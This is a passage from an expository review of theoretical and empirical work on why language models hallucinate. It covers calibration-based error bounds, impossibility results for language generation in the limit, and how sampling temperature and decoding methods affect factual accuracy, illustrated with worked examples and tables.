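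A larger corpus need not have a lower singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that when frequencies follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the corpus grows. An obituary or the minutes of a town meeting may state facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicated documents before training, which leaves fewer repeated facts.

### Judging a statement and generating one

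Kalai and colleagues extend Kalai and Vempala's first result to cover prompts, as well as answers such as "I don't know". They do this by comparing writing with a task that looks easier, judging whether a statement is valid. In their Is-It-Valid problem, half of the examples come from the training distribution and are labelled "valid". The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors and are labelled "error". These labels give a model more help than pretraining does, because ordinary training text contains no labelled errors.

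Some versions of the problem are easy. A model can quickly learn to tell "Greetings" from the misspelling "Greatings", because spelling follows rules. Kalai and colleagues compare the hard versions to sorting photographs of pets by birthday. With millions of labelled photographs, a program could learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of them would let it work out a pet's birthday.

Any language model can act as an Is-It-Valid classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

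err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the classifier gets wrong. To define δ, let T be the set of statements that the classifier accepts. Then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

where p̂(T) is the total probability that the model gives to those statements and p(T) is their share of the training distribution.

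The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the Is-It-Valid examples, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. For the second kind, suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 40% of the training distribution. When δ is small, the model must also give about 40% of its probability to statements that the classifier rejects. Little of this can go to valid statements, because each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all of them together have at most |V|/|E|. The rest must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements are only half of the Is-It-Valid examples, so rejecting 40% of them gives a misclassification rate of 20%.

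### The bound applied to birthdays

The same formula applies to prompts, except that valid and wrong answers are counted separately for each question. For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".

Suppose that people ask about 100 birthdays equally often, that the training text always answers with the right date, and that a model has learned 60 of the dates. For each of the other 40 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right one. It makes no other mistakes, so its misclassification rate is half of 40%, or 20%. The accepted answers are the 60 dates that the model has learned. They have 60% of the model's probability and make up 60% of the training distribution, so δ is zero. The bound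 is then

err ≥ 2 × 0.20 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.395

The model's actual error rate is 0.4 × 364/365, or 0.399, so the bound is almost exact here. It is much less informative about models that treat the unknown birthdays differently:

| Model | Wrong answers | 2 × misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned 60 dates and spreads its guesses evenly for the rest | 39.9% | 40% | 0% | 39.5% |
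| Has learned 60 dates and always gives one wrong date for each of the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% | None |
| Has learned 60 dates and says "I don't know" for the rest | 0% | 40% | 40% | None |
| Says "I don't know" to everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | None |
| Has learned all 100 dates | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

The model that confidently gives wrong dates for the 40 people has the same miscalibration δ as the one that answers "I don't know" about them. Miscalibration is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a model with gaps in its knowledge to avoid errors.

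Kalai and colleagues name three kinds of model that make no errors, but pretraining is unlikely to produce any of them. A model that always abstains is badly miscalibrated, as the table shows. A model that only recites documents from an error-free corpus is also miscalibrated, because it gives true statements outside the corpus no probability. Its δ is about equal to the share of new text that the corpus lacks, which cancels the lower bound on errors. It also lacks breadth, which a separate group of theorems covers. A model that matches the training distribution exactly is perfectly calibrated and never errs, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training text, including nearly every fact that follows no pattern.

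### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining loss is lower for a model that spreads its guesses over the dates than for one that abstains. On the 40 unknown birthdays, the guessing model gives each right date a probability of 1/365, so its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9 per birthday. A model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the dates has a loss of about 8.2. A model that always abstains has an infinite loss, because the training text always gives a date.

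Kalai and colleagues have a more general argument. Multiply the model's probability for every accepted statement by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

L(s) = constant − p(T) ln s + ln(s p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T))

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), and δ is its absolute value. Suppose the accepted statements have 80% of the model's probability but make up only 70% of the training distribution. The slope is then 0.1, so reducing s slightly lowers the loss. Training hasn't reached a minimum as long as some such adjustment would lower the loss.

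This argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also applies to the loss on new text from the same source, but developers can train only on the text they have. A model that trains too long on the same documents can lower its loss on them by memorising them, while becoming overconfident on other text.

The evidence that real base models are calibrated is encouraging but indirect. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched how often its answers were right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. Choosing between four letters is much simpler than writing freely, though, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their kind of calibration may be too hard to measure outside artificial settings. Zucchet and colleagues' small models even became overconfident about people absent from their training text. This is the same direction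 of miscalibration as in the second model in the table, which makes as many errors as the first. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### What if the training text includes "I don't know"?

It seems that adding admissions of ignorance to true training text should solve the problem. To test this idea, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and that the text sometimes gives this answer and sometimes abstains. From N training examples, they count the questions that the text answers exactly once, ignoring abstentions, and divide by N to get the singleton rate, sr. With at least 99% probability,

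err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the bound is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. The statement that a model should err on at least 20% of birthdays is therefore an approximation for a very large corpus.

Abstentions in the text lower the singleton rate, because they count towards N, but they don't remove the errors. Writers say "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, regardless of what the model has failed to learn. A calibrated model learns to abstain on each question about as often as the text does, and guesses the rest of the time. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment worked where ordinary text would not, because they replaced exactly the answers that their own model lacked with "I don't know".

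### Errors that the singleton rate does not explain

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after citing court cases that did not exist. Yet their theorem gives no reason to expect many false references to books and articles. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a title usually appears on web pages, in CVs, in indexes and in other publications, and few titles should be singletons.

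The singleton rate is only a lower limit, so this does not contradict the theorem, but something else must cause these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model's parameters must store much besides titles. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. This agrees with the experiments on storage and recall, in which models failed to produce facts from their training text.

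The Is-It-Valid bound covers such failures because it doesn't depend on why the classifier makes mistakes. A model may be unable to represent the rule at all. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model and two sentences:

- She lost it and was completely out of … her mind.
- He lost it and was completely out of … his mind.

In both cases the trigram model sees only the last two words, "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in each. If that probability is 0.7, the model is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% of the time after "He". The average is 50% whatever the probability. For questions with exactly one right answer among C choices and no option to abstain, the general result is

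err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of this type can achieve. Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, which again gives 50%. More training text can't help, but a model that sees more words can.

Letter counting is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts reliably. Assuming the two had similar training text, the difference comes from the model rather than the data.

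A task can also be too hard for any practical computer. If someone asks a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message, no efficient program can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, so a calibrated model that attempts an answer will often be wrong. Models can also get unusual questions wrong. For example, some models answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text. False training text, which the theorems exclude, adds more errors.

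Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate when it works from a source text. A program could compare each sentence of a summary with the article and discard any that the article doesn't support. Their theorem therefore does not explain the invented details in summaries of BBC articles, for which source-reference divergence is a much better explanation.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

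Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do draw that conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, for every model that a computer can run, calibrated or not. They use a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Suppose we have a numbered list of language models that includes every current design at every stage of training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. If the correct answer to question 1 is defined to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on, then every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all models up to that number, every model makes infinitely many errors.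 Model 5, for example, is wrong on question 5 and every later question.

The proof is valid, but its definition of hallucination is very broad. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output for each question and count any other output as a hallucination, so answering "I don't know" is a hallucination unless that is the correct output.

Kalai and colleagues answer that it is easy to build a model that never hallucinates, using a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to this system too, but it shows only that the system can't answer every question, which hardly anyone would dispute. If hallucination means producing a plausible falsehood, the system never does it. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base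 models, meaning those that training has made calibrated. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, though they argue that scoring rules that reward guessing discourage abstaining.

A further weakness is that Xu and colleagues construct the correct answers to disagree with the models, and nothing suggests that the answers to ordinary questions are arranged like that. Xu and colleagues reply that their result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This is true in the sense that every model fails at some computable problem, but the result doesn't show how often people would ask about such problems.

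Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, examine how often hallucinations must occur. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is a single set of correct answers that no computable model can fully match. But an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a million characters makes infinitely many errors, but almost no user will ever see one. They prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes.

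Suzuki and colleagues' theorem assumes no pattern in the correct answers, so "enough" training data in effect means data that covers nearly all the questions people are likely to ask. Kalai and Vempala's bound also vanishes in that case, because hardly any facts are left unseen. The two results are compatible. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text is a fair sample of true text, and the errors arise because the sample is finite, although Suzuki and colleagues describe the result as depending on a difference between the training distribution and the real world.

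The argument has continued since. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) renews the claim of inevitability, and Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can escape Kalai and Vempala's result simply by giving up calibration. They prove that it cannot. What matters in their analysis is the innovation rate, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training text. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements that the training text lacks. Then

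expected hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, a model that goes beyond its corpus 30% of the time should produce falsehoods at least 29.97% of the time. Spreading its probability widely doesn't help because almost all unseen statements are false, and concentrating it on a few doesn't help because the model can't tell which are true. This confirms that miscalibration doesn't protect the confident guesser in the birthday example. Within this framework, a model is safe only if it never goes beyond its corpus, and even "I don't know" is safe only if the corpus contains it.

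Das and Srivastava also tested the relationship in practice by training simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. Models that innovated more often also hallucinated more often, according to both human and AI judges. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured whether the output made sense, not whether it was true.

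The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. As Das and Srivastava acknowledge, the framework counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text, regardless of what it means. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, where one unseen date is as likely as another, but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can write true sums that no document contains.

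## Can a model cover everything true without saying anything false?

A model that only recites true text avoids falsehoods but has limited breadth, which is how much of the range of valid outputs it can produce. Another group of theorems concerns whether a program can have full breadth without ever being wrong. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, these theorems don't involve calibration, and they assume an endless sequence of true examples.

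### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set up the problem as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a numbered list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The program is given the list. After each example, it must name a string in the secret language that the adversary has not yet revealed. It gets no feedback on whether it was right. The program generates in the limit if it makes no mistakes after some step.

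As a small example, let the strings be the positive integers. The list starts with the set of all positive integers, followed by the set that lacks only 1, the set that lacks only 2, and so on. So either every positive integer is valid, or exactly one is not. Suppose the adversary has revealed 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Then 4 may be invalid, or the adversary may just not have revealed it yet.

The program can limit its mistakes by always naming a number larger than any it has seen. If the invalid number is 12 and the largest number so far is 11, it may name 12 and be wrong. But once the adversary has revealed a number above 12, the program can't make that mistake again. It therefore generates in the limit, though it can't determine at any point whether it will make another mistake.

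Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method generates in the limit for every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because a similar task, which Mark Gold studied in 1967, is usually impossible. Gold asked when a program can identify the secret language, so that from some step onwards it always names the right entry on the list.

No program can do this in the integer example. The adversary withholds 1 and reveals other numbers until the program guesses "all except 1". The program must guess this eventually, because 1 might be invalid. The adversary then reveals 1, does the same with a number that hasn't come up yet, and keeps repeating this. Every number eventually appears, so the right answer is "all positive integers", but the program has guessed wrong infinitely often.

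Generating is easier because the program can choose what to output. If the secret language is some sequence of evenly spaced integers and the adversary has revealed 3 and 7, then the spacing could be 1, 2 or 4. The program doesn't need to determine which, because 11 and 15 are valid in every case.

### How the method loses breadth

A program that trusts the first language on the list that fits all the examples can fail, because true examples can't rule out a candidate that is too large, only one that is too small. In the integer example, the first entry, all positive integers, fits whatever the adversary reveals. If 4 is invalid, the program may keep naming it no matter how many examples it receives.

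Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method looks for smaller candidates. At step t, it considers the first t languages on the list and keeps those that contain all the examples. A kept language is critical if it lies inside every kept language earlier on the list. The critical languages form a chain, each inside the one before, and the program names a string from the last. The examples eventually rule out every earlier language that does not contain the whole secret language, so the secret language permanently joins the chain. From then on, the last language in the chain is either the secret language or a part of it, so every string in it is valid.

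After 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the chain runs from all positive integers to all except 4, so the method avoids 4. The table compares it with two simpler strategies, treating each as a set of claims about which unseen numbers are valid:

| Numbers the program claims | After 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | If all positive integers are valid | If 4 is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those above the largest seen | 10, 11, 12, … | Misses 4, 7 and 8 | Misses 7 and 8 |
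| All unseen numbers | 4, 7, 8, 10, … | Complete, no errors | Complete, but 4 is false |
| All unseen numbers except the smallest | 7, 8, 10, … | Misses 4 | Complete, no errors |

Here the method loses very little breadth, but on other lists the languages in the chain can keep shrinking. Apart from the examples already seen, the last language might contain only every second number, then every fourth, then every eighth. Everything the program names is valid, but it comes from an ever smaller part of the valid outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow part of the valid outputs, and the program's early mistakes to hallucination. They left open whether every successful method must lose breadth.

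### Why full breadth would reveal the language

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a generator usually can't cover a whole language without also producing strings outside it. They consider all the strings a generator could produce after training. The generator has breadth if these include every unseen string of the secret language, and it is consistent if they include nothing else. If no program can identify the languages on a list, no generator can eventually achieve both breadth and consistency.

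The theorem requires that, for any string, it be possible to work out whether the generator could produce it. Kalavasis and colleagues show that every generator that writes one token at a time, as today's language models do, meets this condition.

The proof turns a perfect generator into a program that identifies the language:

1. Suppose that, from some step onwards, the generator can produce exactly the unseen valid strings.
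2. A string is then valid if the adversary has already revealed it or the generator could produce it. Otherwise it is invalid.
3. At step n, use this test on the first n possible strings, and choose the first language on the list that gives the same verdict on all of them.
4. Every wrong language that comes before the right one differs from it on some string, so the test eventually rules it out. From then on, the program always chooses the right language.

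In the integer example, we could tell whether 4 is valid by checking whether the generator could ever produce it. The adversary's examples never show whether 4 is valid, so no generator trained on them can reliably contain that information.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this result also holds when the examples are drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, not just when their order is carefully chosen. Random examples don't remove the difficulty because a valid number may be extremely rare. If 4 comes up once in a billion draws, there is a 99.9% chance that it will be absent from the first million, so its absence is almost no evidence that it is invalid. If breadth isn't required, random examples are enough for any countable list, and the chance of an invalid generator falls exponentially with the number of examples.

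Later work removed the condition on generators. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) proved that no generator can achieve full breadth in a version of the example that includes zero and the negative integers. The original team then extended this result to every countable list whose languages no program can identify, in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024).

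In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which lists of languages a program can identify. Each language L on the list must contain a finite "tell-tale" set of strings, chosen so that no other language on the list both contains those strings and lies entirely within L. In the example, the set of all positive integers has no tell-tale set. The numbers from 1 to 1,000 fail, for instance, because the smaller language "all except 1,001" also contains them. If "all positive integers" is removed from the list, exactly one number is invalid, and the program can always guess that it is the smallest number not yet seen. This guess eventually settles on the right answer.

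So full breadth is possible only for some restricted lists. The regular languages, which very simple pattern-matching machines can recognise, are far simpler than human languages, yet even they fail Angluin's condition.

### What negative examples add

The obstacle disappears if the program also sees invalid strings, labelled as such. In the integer example, labelling 4 as invalid is enough to identify the language. More generally, choosing the first language that fits now works, because negative examples rule out candidates that are too large. Gold had already shown that a program can identify any language on a countable list from a full set of positive and negative examples. Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to build a generator that is both consistent and complete.

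They take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, in which people mark some of a model's outputs as bad. The argument that such feedback helps is convincing, but the theorem assumes far more of it than any developer can collect. Every possible string must eventually receive a correct label, while human raters judge a tiny sample of a model's outputs and sometimes approve false ones.

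Labels also help most when the truth follows a pattern. If someone labels one wrong birthday for Adam Kalai as an error, 364 possible dates remain, and the label gives no information about anyone else's birthday. That is why unseen birthdays are impossible to judge in Kalai and colleagues' Is-It-Valid problem, even though it includes labelled errors.

Charikar and Pabbaraju studied a form of feedback in which the program can check at each step whether one string of its choice is valid. In the integer example, it could check 1, 2, 3 and so on, and would eventually find any invalid number. This is closer to looking something up than to rating answers. The program can get information about exactly the strings it needs to check, but again only as many as it has time for.

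### How much may a generator leave out?

A generator fails to achieve full breadth if it misses even one of infinitely many valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues also define approximate breadth, which allows a generator to miss any finite number of valid strings as long as it outputs nothing false. In the integer example, the program that outputs every number above the largest seen achieves this. A program that outputs every unseen number misses nothing and makes at most one error. The impossibility result for this list therefore depends on requiring both no omissions and no errors.

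Charikar and Pabbaraju's own definition, exhaustive generation, is also more lenient because it counts strings the program named earlier towards its coverage. A program could then ignore the examples and count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If 4 is the only invalid number, the program makes its only mistake at step 4 and eventually names every valid number.

These compromises don't work on every list. Suppose the secret language contains either all integers or all integers from some point upwards, and the adversary has so far revealed nothing below −3. The program may make infinitely many false claims if it claims all the integers below −3, but it may miss infinitely many truths if it claims none of them. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that no program can avoid this problem in the limit, even if it is allowed finitely many errors. Approximate breadth is also impossible for the collection of all regular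 languages.

Another requirement is stability, which means that further examples eventually stop changing what the generator can produce. Kalavasis and colleagues introduced it because practical training methods settle on a final model. With this requirement, approximate breadth becomes as hard as full breadth. In the integer example, the adversary can pick a number in the program's output set, withhold it until the program removes it from the set, then reveal it and withhold another. A program that keeps nearly all the valid numbers in its set must therefore keep changing the set.

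### Measuring breadth as a share

A generator that misses infinitely many truths may still cover most of them. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, therefore measured breadth as a proportion. They put the valid strings in a fixed order, take the first N, and work out what share of them the program names at any point in the game. If O is the set of all strings that the program ever names and K is the secret language, then

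lower density = lim inf (as N → ∞) of |O ∩ {first N strings of K}| / N

The limit inferior (lim inf) is the lowest level the share keeps returning to as N grows. The upper density is the highest such level. If all positive integers are valid and a program outputs every even number, both densities are 1/2. If it outputs only the powers of two, it produces infinitely many valid numbers but only 20 of the first million, and both densities are zero.

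Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method has a density of zero on some lists. Kleinberg and Wei found another method that generates in the limit and always achieves a lower density of at least 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this guarantee to 1/2, the best possible.

The limit of 1/2 arises because the program gets credit only for strings it names before the adversary reveals them, and each side names one string per step. Even if the program knows that all positive integers are valid, the adversary can always take the smallest number left, so the program gets credit for at most about half of them. The limit therefore doesn't mean that an honest model can know only half of what is true.

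In the same work, Kleinberg and Wei let the adversary never reveal part of the language, which is closer to real training text. A program can still generate in the limit if the revealed part is infinite. If that part has a lower density of α, the program can guarantee that its output has a lower density of at least α/2, so examples that cover 60% of the truth allow it to name at least 30%. In the integer example, the adversary might reveal only even numbers while some odd number is invalid. The program can never identify that odd number, but it can eventually name numbers larger than any it has seen without error.

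Positive density shows that a program can avoid falsehoods and still cover more than a vanishing part of the truth. But on some lists, any method that bases its outputs on a working guess about the language must keep returning to guesses that cover almost none of it, though it can also keep returning to guesses that cover nearly all of it.

### Does tolerating errors buy breadth?

Real models never stop making mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) therefore allows infinitely many errors and limits only their rate. A program meets a rate of β if the share of steps at which it is wrong stays at or below β plus a margin that shrinks to zero over time.

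Countable lists don't need this allowance, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method makes only finitely many errors on them. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore study uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list. One of their examples is a tree in which every point branches into two more. The first point holds one string, each point on the next level holds two, each on the level after that three, and so on. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path through the tree.

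When the adversary reveals one string at a point, all the others there must be valid too, so the program can safely name them. Once the adversary has used up the strings at a point, the program has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can always take the other one, which forces one error per level. After 100 levels, the program has taken 5,050 steps and made at least 100 errors, or about 2%. After 1,000 levels, the forced errors make up about 0.2% of the steps, and their rate keeps falling toward zero even though the errors never stop.

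Panigrahi and colleagues prove that every rate above zero is the lowest possible for some collection. They do this by varying how many strings the program can safely name at each point. In the most extreme case, the secret language may be any infinite set of positive integers. If the adversary always reveals a number larger than any named so far by either side, the program never gets an answer right.

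In some collections, allowing a program more errors doesn't let it cover more of the truth. For any density up to 1/2 and any error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection in which a program can achieve both but can't improve either, however much it gives up on the other. They leave open whether there are collections in which a higher error rate allows more breadth. So these theorems don't establish that hallucination and diversity can be smoothly traded against each other, although people often speak of a trade-off between them.

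A program that repeats itself can have a low error rate even when nearly all of its distinct statements are false. If it names one true string 99 times for every new falsehood, it is wrong at only 1% of steps. When Panigrahi and colleagues forbid repetition, the error rate measures the share of distinct statements that are false, and their main results still hold.

### What carries over to real models

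The most useful lesson for real models is that true examples alone don't show which other statements are false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated and however the network is designed, and in the version with random examples it doesn't require an adversary. So there is reason to expect that more true text alone won't produce a model that is both complete and free of errors.

The formal impossibility, however, depends on infinite languages. If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many sets of valid outputs are possible, and a program can identify the right one in the limit. But that may happen only after the examples have included every valid output, so it doesn't help in practice. Similarly, the positive theorems guarantee that errors will eventually stop, but they put no limit on how long this takes, and the program can't detect when it has happened. *Characterizing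 Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes the theoretical model as making minimal assumptions and isolating the informational side of generation from statistics and implementation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that real text has many regularities that a language model can use.

Their positive theorem also assumes that the set of true statements is on a countable list. Such a list can include every set that a finite rule describes, because finite rules can be numbered. But no countable list contains every possible combination of birthdays for an endless series of people. The tree is a better model of such facts, since earlier examples give no clue to the next branch. This is one reason the theorem doesn't conflict with Kalai and Vempala's result.

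Another difference is that the program in the basic game chooses its own topics, while a chatbot's user asks the questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, but they also show that a prompt can force the program to guess. In one example, the two possible languages both contain every string that begins with "a", but one also contains the odd-length strings that begin with "b", and the other contains the even-length ones. Without prompts, a program can be right from the start by producing only strings that begin with "a". If the user asks for a string that begins with "b" before the program has seen an example of one, it has to guess whether the length should be odd or even.

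The definitions of breadth and consistency also don't account for how likely each output is. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, it can produce any string, so it has full breadth and infinitely many possible hallucinations. By this standard, a model that produces a falsehood once in a billion answers is no better than one that does so half the time. Density doesn't solve this, because it depends on which strings a program ever produces, not how often it produces them. Density also depends on the order in which one lists the strings, and true statements have no natural order.

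Finally, the program in the game must always name a string, but real models can decline to answer or say that they are unsure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without an option to abstain, and also altered the models' internal activity. It describes the decision to abstain as a comparison between the model's confidence and a threshold. If the program in the game could abstain, then after seeing 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 it could claim the numbers from 10 upwards and say that it didn't know about 4, 7 and 8. It would still be incomplete, but its user would know where the gaps were.

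## Does sampling for variety make answers less accurate?

The theorems on breadth concern which statements a model can ever produce. How often it produces each one depends partly on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Picking tokens at random makes the text more varied, but it will sometimes produce wrong names or dates.

### How a program picks the next token

In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so a prompt gives the same text every time. In sampling, it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature, T, adjusts these probabilities before the draw. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, the adjusted probability is

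pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Suppose a model has to finish "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in" with one of four years, of which 2019 is right. A model that knows the answer might give 2019 a probability of 0.90 and the other years 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the program squares these numbers to get 0.81, 0.0025, 0.0009 and 0.0004, then divides each by their sum, 0.8138. The probability of 2019 rises to 99.5%. The table also includes a model that doesn't know the year and one that has learned a wrong year:

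| Model | Temperature | 2018 | 2019 (right) | 2020 | 2021 | Chance of a wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the year | 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% | <0.1% | 0.5% |
| Knows the year | 1 | 3% | 90% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Knows the year | 1.5 | 7.8% | 75.3% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Doesn't know | 0.5 | 20.7% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 15.6% | 71.5% |
| Doesn't know | 1 | 23% | 27% | 30% | 20% | 73% |
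| Doesn't know | 1.5 | 23.7% | 26.4% | 28.3% | 21.6% | 73.6% |
| Has learned a wrong year | 0.5 | 0.3% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Has learned a wrong year | 1 | 4% | 20% | 6% | 70% | 80% |
| Has learned a wrong year | 1.5 | 8.4% | 24.4% | 10.9% | 56.3% | 75.6% |

A high temperature reduces accuracy most when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. When the model spreads its probability fairly evenly over many answers, temperature hardly matters. When a wrong year is the most likely answer, a higher temperature helps slightly, but 2021 remains the most likely because temperature never changes how the tokens are ranked.

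Two common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, the model that has learned the year still outputs 2020 in 5.3% of draws. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.85, it leaves only 2019 for the model that has learned the year, but all four years for the model that hasn't.

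### The cost of randomness in earlier models

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on conversations whose replies draw on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl". One of the model's replies wrongly named Dahl as the author of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. Annotators judged 300 replies for each of five decoding methods, including beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable.

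| Decoding method | Hallucinated | Supported by the facts | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

Dziri and colleagues concluded that more diverse, less generic replies come with more hallucination. The gap between greedy decoding and top-k sampling supports this, but the two nucleus settings support it less well, since p = 0.5 is much less random than p = 0.9 and the model hallucinated at least as often with it. Randomness also can't explain the hallucinations in a fifth of the model's greedy replies. A likelier cause is source-reference divergence, because 54.8% of the replies in the dataset mention names that the supplied facts and the conversation don't support.

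In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) studied base models that write without a source. Their 16,000 prompts included true sentences, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath", and false ones, such as "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol". The models continued each prompt, and a program compared the continuations with Wikipedia to calculate two measures. The entity error is the share of names, dates and similar items that don't appear in the relevant article. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that follow from a Wikipedia sentence, according to a trained classifier.

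Both measures are rough, since a correct name can be missing from an article. On 200 continuations, they correlated strongly with one researcher's judgements (−0.77 and 0.81), but less strongly with a majority vote that included two crowd workers (−0.46 and 0.47).

The five models had all trained on the same text. On true prompts, they scored as follows:

| Parameters | Entity error, nucleus (p = 0.9) | Entity error, greedy | Entailment, nucleus | Entailment, greedy | Repetition, greedy |
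|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 59.1% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 45.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 15.9% |

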